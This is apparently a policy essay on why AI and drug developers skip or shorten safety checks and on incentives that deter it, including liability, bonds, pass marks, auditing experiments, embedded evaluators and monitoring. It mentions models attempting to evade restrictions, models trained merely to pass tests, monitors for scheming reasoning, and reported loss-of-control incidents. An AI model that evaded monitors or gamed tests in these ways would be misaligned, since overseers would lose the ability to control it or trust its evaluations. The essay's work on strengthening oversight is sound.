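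Anthropic also warned investors that its models may develop too quickly to leave enough time to evaluate and safeguard them, as CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* (2026) reported. Its safety checks could therefore be shortened even if the company never decides to shorten them. Separately, the company reported that about 6% of its AI research computing went to safety work in a sample week in July. One week is a small sample, and computing power doesn't measure how long evaluators get with a model, but the figure gives some idea of how much computing the company could still move to safety work.

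Some statements in Anthropic's prospectus are stronger evidence than others. Jay Ritter, a finance professor, told CBS News that companies commonly list a wide range of risks. They have good reason to, because investors can sue over concealed risks. A warning that safety measures "may" reduce revenue therefore shows only that Anthropic's lawyers thought it possible. The statement that the company had already delayed a training run is stronger evidence, because it is a factual claim for which the company could be liable if it were false.

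In thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz thought that Anthropic played down its willingness to pay for safety in the filing because it wanted to look like a normal company. He also concluded that, apart from embedding evaluators, the company did not intend to slow down unless the whole industry did. Amodei's essay had a different audience and presented restraint as leadership. Anthropic had reason to minimise the delay in the prospectus and to emphasise it in the essay, but it reported one in both, which makes it more likely that there really was a delay.

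The prospectus and the essay may describe the same delay. Tech Trenches assumes so and accuses Anthropic of presenting the delay to investors as a risk and later to the public as a virtue. The dates are consistent with a single delay, but the descriptions differ slightly. The prospectus mentioned a delay of more than a month and theft of the weights, while the essay gave at least six weeks and also mentioned alignment.

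### Can outsiders verify the pauses?

Outsiders can confirm that OpenAI did not release GPT-6.1 Astra in September because releases are public, but they can't see a training run. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, that nobody will see pretraining begin, and that the company alone decides when its safety work is good enough. OpenAI's two-week pause in August is hard to verify for the same reason. Reuters asked when it had begun, and OpenAI did not reply.

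The pauses may still have been real. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees in September, and many would know if a supposedly delayed run had secretly started. A false statement in the prospectus would also expose the company to lawsuits, which is why Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic probably rescheduled something.

Showing that safety caused the delay is much harder. Training runs also slip because equipment arrives late, a design fails or staff are busy with another product, and an outsider couldn't tell these causes apart from the delay alone. The transfer of more than 100 employees is better evidence of motive than the date, because it took people away from capability work. Embedded evaluators could check the original schedule and confirm when training starts, if the company gives them access to this information and lets them publish their findings.

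The release hold is difficult to measure for another reason. Scripps News, carrying a CNN report, noted that Anthropic had continued to release new models in recent months, including updates to Mythos and Fable. These updates came out on 9 November, ten days before the company's shares began trading. They are consistent with a hold that applied only to more capable models. But unless Anthropic names the models it held back and their original release dates, outsiders cannot tell how much business it gave up.

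### The share price

On 30 November, the day of Amodei's essay, Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% to $106.45, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Several other things could have moved the price that day, so the rise doesn't show that investors reward caution or even tolerate it.

The most obvious other explanation for the rise in Anthropic's shares is that the index provider MSCI was adding the company to its global indexes at the close of trading, so funds that track those indexes had to buy the shares whatever they thought of the essay. The shares were up about 7% in the morning, so more than half of the day's rise came later. Investors may already have known about the delay, since the prospectus had disclosed one five weeks earlier. The essay also proposed new laws, and investors who expected those laws to burden smaller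 competitors could have bought the shares even if they disliked the delay.

The price was also unusually volatile. Anthropic had sold its shares at $83 eleven days before. The company's value reached $2 trillion on the first day of trading, then fell by roughly a third to about $1.3 trillion. A rise of 16% stands out less against swings of that size. To isolate the effect of a delay, researchers would need to study many such announcements and compare each company's shares with the rest of the market on the same day.

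Investors have limited power over Anthropic, even when their view is clear. The founders jointly control a single share that carries 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, so the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) describes public shareholders as having no voice in how the company is run. They can still sell, and a falling share price could make it harder for Anthropic to raise money or keep staff who own shares. But Anthropic had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, and it then raised another $81 billion from the share sale. With that much money, it doesn't need investors' approval for a six-week delay.

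That freedom can also weaken a check, as it seems to have done at the cash-rich early-stage drug companies Guedj and Scharfstein studied. Anthropic's founders can afford either to pause or to carry on when their evaluations look bad.

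## Making a check worth running for the developer

A developer with Anthropic's reserves can afford to pause for a safety check, but it still needs a reason to, and it has one if it expects to do better with the check than without it. Sometimes correcting the developer's calculations is enough to create that expectation. If skipping the check really would leave the developer better off, somebody has to change what it gains or loses from running or skipping it.

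### Correcting the valuation

An analyst who removes or shortens a stage should re-estimate every later probability before looking at the project's new value. Removing a check can't improve any candidate, so if the project's overall chance of success rises by more than the share of good candidates that the check was rejecting in error, the estimates contain a mistake.

In the worked example, deleting the check seemed to raise the chance of success from 56% to 80%. That would be right only if 24 of the 30 rejected candidates would have succeeded. If only three of the 30 were as good as the ones that passed, the correct figure is about 58%, and the project is worth 38.4 without the check and 37 with it. Skipping the check can therefore still be worth more after the correction, but by 1.4 instead of 23.

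Historical averages can't supply the new probabilities. *Concept and application of the probability of pharmacological success (PoPS)*, a position paper on drug development, recommends assessing an early compound's own strength, allowing for all the uncertainties about it, before deciding whether to continue developing it. An estimate made this way should fall when a test is missing.

The model should also subtract harm to outsiders from the project's value. If the next stage can't detect the defects and each defective product causes harm of 500, the expected harm from skipping the check is 0.24 × 500, or 120. This lowers the project's value without the check from 60 to −60, so the check is worth running.

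This correction helps a company that wants to avoid harm but has been using a flawed spreadsheet. It doesn't remove the 23 that the company gains by skipping the check. The harm figure is also a guess, and a manager who wants to skip the check only has to argue that the harm is below 96. Someone outside the project should therefore estimate the harm, preferably before the project has a release date.

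### Liability, insurance, bonds and fines

Under full liability, skipping the check is unprofitable for a developer that can pay the full 120. But because of the judgment-proof problem, a developer that can pay only 80 has an expected liability of 19.2, which is less than the 23 it gains by skipping. Courts would have to be able to collect about 96 from the developer to deter it.

A wealthy developer may also escape part of the bill. If the harm is 500, liability works as long as the developer expects to pay at least 19% of it, so victims don't have to win every case. Liability is also weak against harms that are slow to appear. At a discount rate of 11%, a bill that arrives 16 years later is worth less than a fifth of its face value today, so the expected 120 no longer outweighs a gain of 23.

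Each of the other measures addresses some of these weaknesses. All must be larger when a rival is close, because a developer that would lose its lead by running the check gains 55 by skipping it.

| Measure | What deters skipping when the gain is 23 | What deters skipping when the gain is 55 |
|---|---|---|
| Liability | Paying at least 96 whenever harm occurs | Paying at least 229 |
| Compulsory insurance | A premium at least 23 higher without the check | A premium at least 55 higher |
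| Bond | A deposit of at least 96, lost if harm occurs | A deposit of at least 229 |
| Fine for skipping, with a 10% chance of detection | A fine of at least 230 | A fine of at least 550 |

Compulsory insurance makes the developer pay for possible harm before it happens, so the developer's lack of assets matters less. An insurer that can see whether the check took place would charge about 120 for an unchecked project and almost nothing for a checked one, so the developer would run the check.

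An insurer that can't tell which developers run the check has to charge them all the same premium. If half of all developers skip the check, a premium of 60 covers the expected harm. A careful developer's project is then worth 37 − 60, or −23, while a careless developer breaks even, so the careful developer leaves the market. Whether insurance helps therefore depends on how well the insurer can inspect the work, and poor inspection can make matters worse. Insurers may also refuse to cover a catastrophe, or cap what they will pay for one.

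With a bond, the developer deposits money before release and loses it if the product does harm. A deposit of 96 makes the check worthwhile whether the harm would be 500 or 50,000, although it would compensate victims for very little of the larger harm. The deposit also gives the developer a reason to act on a bad result, because a developer that released a product it knew was defective would lose the deposit 80% of the time.

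A bond works only if the harm appears and someone can attribute it to the product before the developer gets its money back. It also costs careful developers money. If a developer's capital costs 11% a year and the deposit earns 4%, a bond of 96 costs nearly 7 a year. A large company could easily afford that, but a small one might be unable to raise the deposit, however safe its product was.

A regulator can fine a developer for skipping a check without waiting for someone to be hurt or proving what caused an injury. To deter skipping, the fine multiplied by the probability of detection must exceed what the developer gains by skipping the check. If the developer can pay no more than 80, inspectors need at least a 29% chance of catching it.

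Shortened checks are much harder to detect than omitted ones. Suppose the fine is 80, and inspectors catch half of all omissions but only a tenth of shortened checks. Omitting the check gains the developer 23 but costs it 40 in expected fines. The half-price check described earlier, which misses half the defects, gains it 11.5 and costs only 8 in expected fines. The fine would deter the developer from omitting the check but not from shortening it.

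All these figures come from the worked example, not from studies of how developers respond. Anthropic's warning to investors about sweeping regulation suggests that AI developers take legal risk seriously, but it isn't evidence that any of them tested more as a result.

### A pass mark that deters bad products

Where a developer must pass a check before it can sell, the regulator can make bad products unprofitable through its choice of pass mark. Suppose a submission costs c and approval is worth R. A developer that knows its product is bad, but would pass by luck with probability α, expects to earn

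α × R − c

A developer with a defective product expects to lose by running the check if the false-pass rate α is below c/R, where c is the cost of the check and R is the payoff from passing. With a cost of 5 and a payoff of 100, α must be below 5% to deter the developer. R should account for later costs and the chance of failing later stages. If the developer must still spend 20 and the next stage passes 80% of defective products, a pass is worth 0.8 × 100 − 20 = 60, and the limit rises to about 8%.

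*An economic theory of statistical testing* (Tetenov, 2016) showed that a regulator can screen out undesirable applicants by committing to a test set at this ratio. *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which a drug trial costs $10 million and leads to approval of 5% of ineffective drugs and 80% of effective ones. If approval is worth $100 million, a company that knows its drug is ineffective loses $5 million on average by running the trial, so it doesn't run one. If approval is worth $1 billion, the same company expects to gain $40 million. If there were 20 ineffective drugs for every effective one, 56% of approved drugs would then be ineffective.

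Lowering the false-pass rate to 0.5% removes the profit, but it also makes effective drugs less likely to be approved. If the trial result follows a normal distribution, an effective drug's chance of passing the same trial falls from 80% to about 46%. Restoring it to 80% would take nearly 90% more patients. A company with an effective drug worth $1 billion would pay for them, but one with a drug for a rare disease might not be able to afford them.

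A single pass mark is therefore too strict for some products and too lax for others. Tetenov calculated a level of around 15% for an average phase 3 trial, which means that approval is worth only six or seven times the cost of the trial. Bates and colleagues were more concerned about highly profitable drugs. They assumed phase 3 costs of $50 million and compared three simplified versions of the FDA's requirements:

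| Evidence required | Chance that a placebo passes | Profit at which a placebo breaks even | Expected gain from a placebo worth $10 billion if approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two successful trials | 0.0625% | $80 billion | −$44 million |
| One trial with a stronger result | 0.5% | $10 billion | 0 |
| Success in either of two trials | 4.94% | about $1 billion | $444 million |

The last row is looser than the FDA's normal practice, but Bates and colleagues note that the agency approved the drug aducanumab after one trial with a statistically significant result and one without. The cost estimate also matters, because published figures for phase 3 trials range from about $20 million to more than $300 million, and a company hoping for a lucky result would choose a small, cheap trial.

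The pass mark deters only companies that know their product is bad. In the $1 billion example with the stricter standard, a company that thinks its drug has a 2% chance of working has about a 1.4% chance of approval. That chance has an expected value of $14 million, so the company will still pay $10 million for the trial.

*Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (2025) has the regulator choose its threshold by weighing wrongly approved products against wrongly rejected ones. This seems right when the regulator knows roughly what mix of products to expect. Bates and colleagues consider a regulator that doesn't know the mix, and prove that it gets the best worst-case outcome only if developers of bad products can't expect a profit. If nearly every applicant has a bad product, any rule that lets them expect a profit does harm, while a rule that deters them leaves the public no worse off than if nobody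 had applied.

They also propose replacing the single pass mark with an earnings cap that rises with the strength of the evidence. If a submission costs 5, the regulator could let a product earn up to 25 for passing a test that a fifth of bad products pass, or up to 100 for passing one that only a twentieth pass. Either way, a bad product earns on average no more than the cost of submitting it. An AI developer might similarly get permission for a small release on moderate evidence and a general release on strong evidence.

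The rule is harder to apply to AI because evaluators rarely know how often a dangerous model would pass their tests. A test for the wrong danger may pass nearly all dangerous models, however strict its statistics. Automation adds a second difficulty by lowering the cost of a submission. If an automated evaluation costs 0.5 instead of 5 and release is still worth 100, the false-pass rate has to fall to 0.5%. Cheaper checks give honest developers less reason to skip them but make it easier for others to gamble on a lucky pass.

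### Repeated attempts

A developer may be able to retake a check after failing it. With a false-pass rate of 10%, a bad product has a 65% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts, because 0.9¹⁰ is about 0.35. At 5%, the chance is still 40%.

Whether this breaks the c/R rule depends on whether the developer pays for each retry. If every attempt costs 5 and has a 5% chance of winning 100, the developer gains nothing on average by retrying. But if the developer pays 5 once and then reruns the test for free, ten attempts give about a 40% chance of winning 100, for an expected gain of about 35. To keep the total false-pass rate across ten attempts at 5%, the regulator would have to lower the rate for each attempt to about 0.5%.

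*A model of multiple hypothesis testing*, by Viviano, Wüthrich and Niehaus, reaches the same conclusion about companies that test several hypotheses. The standard should become stricter when costs are fixed, but it needs no adjustment when costs rise in proportion to the number of tests. *Incentive-Compatible Critical Values*, by McCloskey and Michaillat, derives stricter thresholds for research results by assuming that researchers will keep searching for a significant result. Automated AI evaluations are close to the fixed-cost case, because a developer that has built the test can usually repeat it cheaply.

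Counting attempts is awkward when a developer gathers evidence continuously and stops when it likes the result. Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas (2026), in *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation*, solve this with a running evidence score. They design the score so that a bad product's average is never above 1, however the developer decides when to stop. A bad product therefore has at most a one-in-ten chance of ever reaching a score of 10 and a one-in-a-hundred chance of ever reaching 100.

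The regulator can attach rewards to these levels. If the developer pays 5 to enter, the regulator could offer 25 when the score first reaches 10 and another 250 when it reaches 100. A developer with a bad product would collect at most 2.5 on average from each reward, so it can't expect a profit however often it looks at the data. The developer also has no reason to hide when it looked.

The developer does have a reason to hide bad data. The guarantee fails if the developer can leave out failed runs or start again with a fresh score, and Chugg and colleagues' version charges nothing for additional rounds of testing. A developer that changes its model after a failure has a fair claim to a new test, since the fault may be gone. The evaluator then has to judge whether the change fixed the danger or only taught the model to pass the test.

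### Rewarding people for stopping

The measures so far act on the company, but managers may have their own reasons to continue with a bad project. In Guedj and Scharfstein's example, a manager with a private benefit of 10 from continuing would accept a project with a 10% chance of success, although shareholders would want at least 20%. Paying the manager a bonus of 10 for a justified stop would make the manager require 20% too. A bonus of 20 would be too much, because the manager would then abandon any project with less than a 30% chance, including some that shareholders would want to keep.

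By contrast, AstraZeneca judged its research teams by how many compounds they had in testing, so the teams promoted any candidate that met a minimal standard. *At AstraZeneca, Occasion for Introspection* (Krol, 2014) describes an internal review of the drug company's projects from 2005 to 2010. An unusually large share passed phase 1 and then failed in phase 2. One project's seven back-up compounds all failed because of the same toxic effect. About half of the company's candidates were back-ups, according to pharmaphorum's *AstraZeneca now led by science, not commercial milestones, says R&D head*.

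From 2011, AstraZeneca asked teams to show that they had the right biological target, tissue, safety, patients and commercial potential. Its research head called the change a move from "milestone seeking" to "truth seeking". Krol reports that the early pipeline shrank and phase 1 success rates fell, while preclinical and phase 2 success rates rose. One would expect these results if the company had started to stop weak drugs sooner.

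The share of AstraZeneca's drug candidates that got through phase 3 rose from 4% in 2005–2010 to 19% in 2012–2016. According to Endpoints News' *AstraZeneca’s outgoing R&D chief Mene Pangalos reflects on a 14-year R&D turnaround*, the industry average fell from 6% to 4% over the same period, so easier conditions across the industry can't explain the improvement.

It is much less clear how much the new incentives contributed. AstraZeneca also changed how it validated targets, chose patients, assessed safety and used laboratory models, as Filipova, Fox and colleagues (2026) point out in *Six decades of evidence*. They were replying to a critic of their work on animal testing, which several of them campaign against, but the point applies equally to incentives. BioCentury's *R is for readout* (2018) cautioned that the results covered well-established targets and conventional types of drug. A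 company that starts from an unusually bad period is also likely to improve somewhat by chance.

A company can raise its success rate without producing more drugs. If it starts 100 drug candidates and 4% succeed, it gets four drugs. If it starts 20 and 19% succeed, it still gets about four, but it spends far less and gives fewer patients a drug that doesn't work.

*A decade of innovation in pharmaceutical R&D* (Owens, Raddad and colleagues, 2015) describes Chorus, a small, independent unit within Eli Lilly that takes drugs from candidate selection to the first evidence that they work in patients. Its approach was "quick win, fast fail". *Open innovation and external sources of innovation* (Schuhmacher, Gassmann and colleagues, 2018) reports that by 2016 Chorus had 40 staff and 15 projects, and spent three-quarters of its budget on outside work for those projects. Its managers had few laboratories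 or permanent teams to keep busy, so they probably had less to lose from ending a project.

Figures attributed to Owens and colleagues' paper put Chorus's phase 2 success rate at 54%, compared with 29% for Lilly's traditional organisation, and its productivity at three to ten times as high. Chorus specialised in drugs with less proven targets, which should have made success harder. But the two groups tested different drugs, and a phase 2 pass rate alone can't show whether Chorus chose better drugs or applied a lower standard.

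The claimed savings also vary widely. In 2007, the head of Chorus claimed that it had cut 12 to 18 months from early development and reduced spending from $30 million to $3 million (In Vivo Blog, 2007). Pharmafile later reported Lilly's claim that Chorus reached decisions about 12 months sooner at about half the cost of the industry's usual model. Both claims come from the company, and they may use different comparisons.

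Lilly as a whole did not do well in this period. Schuhmacher, Gassmann and Hinder (2016), in *Changing R&D models in research-based pharmaceutical companies*, calculated that from 2006 to 2014 Lilly spent about $10.1 billion on research for each new drug approved, compared with AstraZeneca's $6.4 billion. This is weak evidence against Chorus, because Chorus handled few of Lilly's drugs, and most of those would have taken years to reach approval.

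Both companies wanted to stop weak drugs because late failures were expensive for them. But when a safety check protects outsiders, the owners can lose money by acting on it. In the example with undetectable defects, stopping a defective candidate costs the owners 60, so they have no financial reason to pay a manager to do it. Bonuses for justified stops can correct a conflict between managers and owners, but when the owners gain from the release, someone else has to provide the incentive to stop it.

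### Error budgets

Software companies can block a team's releases when its service is too unreliable. Google's reliability engineers popularised a way to do this called an error budget. A service's managers choose a target, such as 99.9% of requests succeeding over 30 days. The remaining 0.1% is the budget, equivalent to about 43 minutes of complete failure. Developers can release new features until the budget is used up, then they stop and work on reliability until the service is back within its target.

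The error budget gives a team that wants to release often a selfish reason to test. In Google's canary example, a faulty version fails 20% of requests. Releasing it to everyone uses up the month's budget in less than four hours. If it gets only 5% of traffic, the budget lasts three days, which leaves much more time to notice the fault and restore the old version. The budget also protects developers from excessive caution, because a reviewer can't easily object to a release when the service is comfortably above its target.

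The method works because small failures are frequent enough to measure. A team that cuts its testing will usually see more errors within days and lose its right to release soon afterwards, so the people who decided to skip the check bear the consequences while they still remember the decision.

Rare catastrophes give no such warning. Suppose skipping a check raises the chance of a disaster from 1% to 2% a year. A team that skips it will still have a clean record in 98 years out of 100, and under an error budget it would be allowed to release faster. When a disaster happens, the penalty comes too late and is too small. At a target of 99.9%, one day of complete failure uses up 33 months of budget, but stopping releases for 33 months would not undo the damage. CrowdStrike's earlier updates of the same type had worked on customers' computers, so an error budget based on crashes would not have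 stopped the one that failed.

An AI developer could instead set a budget for near misses, such as attempts by a model to get around its restrictions, and agree in advance to pause after a certain number. Near misses are more common than disasters, but the budget would be useful only if they became more frequent as the danger grew. It would also give the developer a reason to look for fewer of them, since a team with weak monitoring would use up its budget more slowly than a team that caught every attempt.

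## Making a gate hard to skip while the incentive remains

Fines, bonds and insurance rarely cancel everything a developer gains by skipping a check. A gate therefore needs rules that still work when the people running a project would gain by skipping it. They can omit the check, shorten it, weaken it by testing less or testing the wrong thing, or override the result. Most rules stop only one or two of these, so a developer that can't use one method may switch to another.

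### Six rules and how to get around them

| Rule | What it mainly prevents | How a developer could still evade it |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the pass mark before anyone sees results | Overriding a bad result by calling it a pass | Choose an easy pass mark, or change the policy before the test |
| Stop unless the evidence is complete | Omission | Submit a thin report and call it complete |
| Guarantee testers a minimum of time and access | Shortening | Start the clock before their access works |
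| Test the final model, and test again after material changes | Testing something other than the product | Call every change minor |
| Record and publish overrides | Secret overrides and omissions | Give vague reasons, or keep no record |
| Put the decision outside the product team | Overrides driven by a deadline | Appoint someone compliant, or let senior managers overrule them |

A manager who sees the results before choosing a standard can often find one that the model meets. If a dangerous model has a 10% chance of passing each of five independent tests, a manager who decides afterwards which test counts has a 41% chance of finding one that the model passed.

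A company can also change the standard before the test. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define its fourth safety level, ASL-4, by the time one of its models reached ASL-3. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported in May 2025 that the company had released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 protections without fully defining ASL-4. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that its current policy set capability thresholds for ASL-4. But the current policy lacked the detailed warning-sign tests that the original had promised. One remedy is to let companies revise their standards at any time but apply each revision only to models they have not started training.

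A threshold is also easier to evade if only the developer can measure it. On 30 November 2026 OpenAI proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). It wants to base them partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist accepts that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses improvements that come from step-by-step reasoning. A developer could therefore stay within the limit while its models became much more capable. OpenAI has published its models' scores, but they come from internal code and outsiders can't verify them.

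Making "stop" the default puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue, so a reviewer who lacks evidence doesn't have to persuade everyone else to wait. OpenAI now applies this default to serious security alerts during training. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company expects its teams to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, OpenAI has also built a central control that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds and doesn't rely on each research team to build its own off switch. Staff in a hurry could still dismiss real alerts as false, so someone outside the team should recheck a sample of the dismissals.

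A minimum testing period should begin when the testers confirm that their access works. It should also guarantee a minimum number of attempts, so that a usage limit can't cancel out the extra time. Qi's doubtful argument that compulsory delays can backfire doesn't apply here, because it concerned a delay without any testing.

The need to test the final model became clear with GPT-4. According to *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, the group that later became METR could not reliably judge the launched model's risks without examining the final version and fine-tuning it itself. Testers also need to see the model with and without its safeguards. In *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4o and o1, both then in wide use, answered 70 to 75% of questions on hazardous chemistry correctly, but GPT-4o complied with half of dangerous requests and o1 with fewer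 than 15%. The two models would have looked equally risky if only their knowledge had been tested. Testing only refusals would not have shown what a thief could do with o1 after removing its safeguards.

The developer can list in advance which changes count as material, to limit later arguments. The list might include further training, new tools, looser safeguards and a much larger group of users. Small changes should be counted together, because otherwise a developer could replace most of a model through minor updates that are not material individually.

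Polinsky and Shavell showed in a model that a duty to publish bad results can discourage testing. A developer should therefore also have to publish which required tests it did not run, which would make ignorance a weaker excuse. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes OpenAI's advice to keep records of AI agents' actions in storage that nobody can edit. Companies could store records of their gate decisions the same way.

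If a company leaves something out of the record, an employee may be the only person who can reveal it. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* argues that whistleblowing is probably the only way for outsiders to learn whether companies apply their voluntary standards. It also criticises OpenAI for running its reporting channel through its legal team, which would have to defend the company against the complaints it receives.

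Moving the decision outside the product team removes the pressure of that team's deadline, but everyone in the company may still gain from the release. At OpenAI, that includes the leaders who can overrule the safety advisers. An outside tester might be more independent, depending on who chooses and pays the tester.

### The Gujarat auditing experiment

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested this in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, the state had required heavily polluting factories to submit an environmental audit every year. Certified private auditors visited each plant three times a year, measured its air and water pollution, and reported to the state regulator.

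Under the system's strict rules, auditors needed recertification every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years running, and could lose their licence for a false report. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so auditors can't have been taking all the required measurements. Auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees.

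The experiment covered 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly placed 233 of them in a reformed system and left the other 240 in the old one. The reform had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- Auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a common pool, which covered the cost of the work and a small profit.
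- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds of a repeat check but not which plants would get one.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeat checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

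Near the end of the second year, the researchers arranged the same repeat checks at a sample of plants in the old system, without telling the auditors in advance.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely showed pollution below the legal limit, and many of the false readings were only just below it. The reform cut false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some auditors worked in both systems at once and reported more honestly under the reformed one, so the improvement came from the new arrangements and not from better auditors.

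The reformed plants also polluted less, with average pollution 0.21 standard deviations lower in an independent survey about six months after the last audit visits. The dirtiest plants cut pollution the most. They faced the greatest risk from an honest report, because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. They argue that the changes depend on one another. Without repeat checks, a plant could bribe its assigned auditor. If plants could still choose their auditors, those known for leniency would keep winning business. A randomly assigned auditor who was paid too little would have to skip measurements.

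The reform did not stop plants from skipping the audit. In the first year, 70% of the reformed plants submitted one, compared with 74% of the others. In the second year, the figures were 70% and 64%. Neither difference was statistically significant. Some of the plants that submitted no audit had closed or claimed that the rule did not cover them, but others risked the official penalty, which was closure. Auditors also continued to arrange their visits in advance, so a plant could run more cleanly on the day.

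### Evaluators inside AI companies

AI companies choose their own embedded evaluators, which is an important similarity to Gujarat's old system. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) compares these evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but a regulator with legal power over the bank appoints those supervisors.

In other ways, the evaluators have better terms than Gujarat's auditors did. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have desks, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly object to redactions without revealing the redacted content.

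Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, which is reviewing Anthropic's work on biological and chemical weapons, is in the lowest of three access tiers and needs approval to publish. Reuters had earlier reported that Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they worried about trade secrets.

Apollo Research, a testing organisation, has six people at OpenAI for four months. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information but not findings that are merely unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo can say so.

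For outside evaluators, money may be less of a problem than access to models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic wants evaluators who own no shares in the company and don't depend on it financially. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it has little need for any one developer's fees, but it still needs developers' permission to see their next models.

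The Gujarat reform suggests that someone other than the developer should assign the evaluator, pay them from a common fund, and have a second evaluator repeat some of the work. Repeat checks should be easier for AI than for pollution, because a factory's emissions change from day to day, while two evaluators can test exactly the same saved model.

Randomly assigning evaluators to AI developers would be harder than assigning auditors to the Gujarat plants. Dozens of certified firms audited the plants, whereas few organisations can test a frontier model, and one that moves between developers will learn their secrets. METR already keeps its team at Anthropic separate from its other staff. The bigger difference is that the Gujarat plants probably cut their pollution because they expected the regulator to punish them after a bad report, whereas the AI evaluators' terms cover access and publication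 and leave the release decision to the developer.

### Stage reviews, safety cases and waiting periods

OpenAI said on 18 November 2026 that its safety reviews between stages cover the safeguards as well as the model, because it relies on different protections at each stage. During training, the company depends mainly on isolation and monitoring. Once employees can connect the model to their own files and tools, the model's behaviour matters more.

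A compulsory review makes it harder to skip a check or leave it until the day of release, but it does less to prevent an override. OpenAI wrote that its decisions "may be reviewed" with its Safety Advisory Group, so the group does not have to see every decision. The board committee that oversees the decisions belongs to the OpenAI Foundation. The company that wants to advance the model still decides whether the evidence is good enough.

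Safety cases can expose a weak check more reliably. A developer has to write down why it believes a system is safe and attach evidence to each step, so an omitted test leaves a visible gap. Apollo's work at OpenAI shows what such steps might look like. It is examining four claims:

- Training did not reward models for working against their developers.
- Demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour.
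- Models have not tried it during internal use.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

Each claim in a safety case could be false, and a reader can ask for the evidence behind any of them. But a skilled writer can make a persuasive case from poor evidence, so a developer should pay someone to look for flaws in it. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that they are harder to make rigorous for AI than for aircraft or nuclear plants. Its September guidelines covered only reinforcement learning, not the use of models after training.

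Anthropic is trying a 14-day waiting period between training a model that advances the frontier and using it for research on more capable successors. Safety and security work is exempt once the company has cleared the model for internal use. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei wants a law requiring all frontier developers to wait 60 to 90 days. A qualified agency could extend the period, and regulators could block training, internal use or release if they found the risk unacceptable.

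If a company trained two such models a year, a 14-day wait would take up about 8% of each cycle, and a wait of 60 to 90 days would take up a third to a half. The actual slowdown would be smaller, because researchers could keep working with the previous model. A wait improves safety only if people use the time to study the new model. It can't prevent harm during training because it begins afterward, so Amodei also wants companies to assess the risks before each training run.

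The exemption is the easiest part to exploit. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that Anthropic itself decides what counts as safety work or capability work. Research on making a model follow instructions, for example, could plausibly be either. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* adds that Amodei presented the company's measures as experiments, not permanent commitments. His proposed power to block a model would be much harder to evade than a wait, but he has not suggested specific capability thresholds for using it.

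### Binding and voluntary duties

In December 2026, developers in Europe and California have some binding duties, but many of the strictest commitments remain voluntary.

| Source | Status | Main duties for frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Binding | Evaluate the most capable general-purpose models, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary to sign | Follow a detailed method of meeting the Act's duties |
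| California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act | Binding | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report serious incidents |
| New York's RAISE Act | Binding from 1 January 2027 | Publish safety protocols, report serious incidents |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Voluntary | Maintain internal controls and accept independent assessments |

The EU rules address changes made after a test. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI has committed to revise its risk reports after such changes and to consider at least every six months whether the reports for its most capable models need updating. The Act allows fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

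Under California's law, a developer that ignores its own published framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. That penalty alone can't deter a developer that expects to gain more from one early release. The state can also sue, and ITPro reports that California took OpenAI to court in November, with its attorney general citing 80 incidents as signs of a "loss of control".

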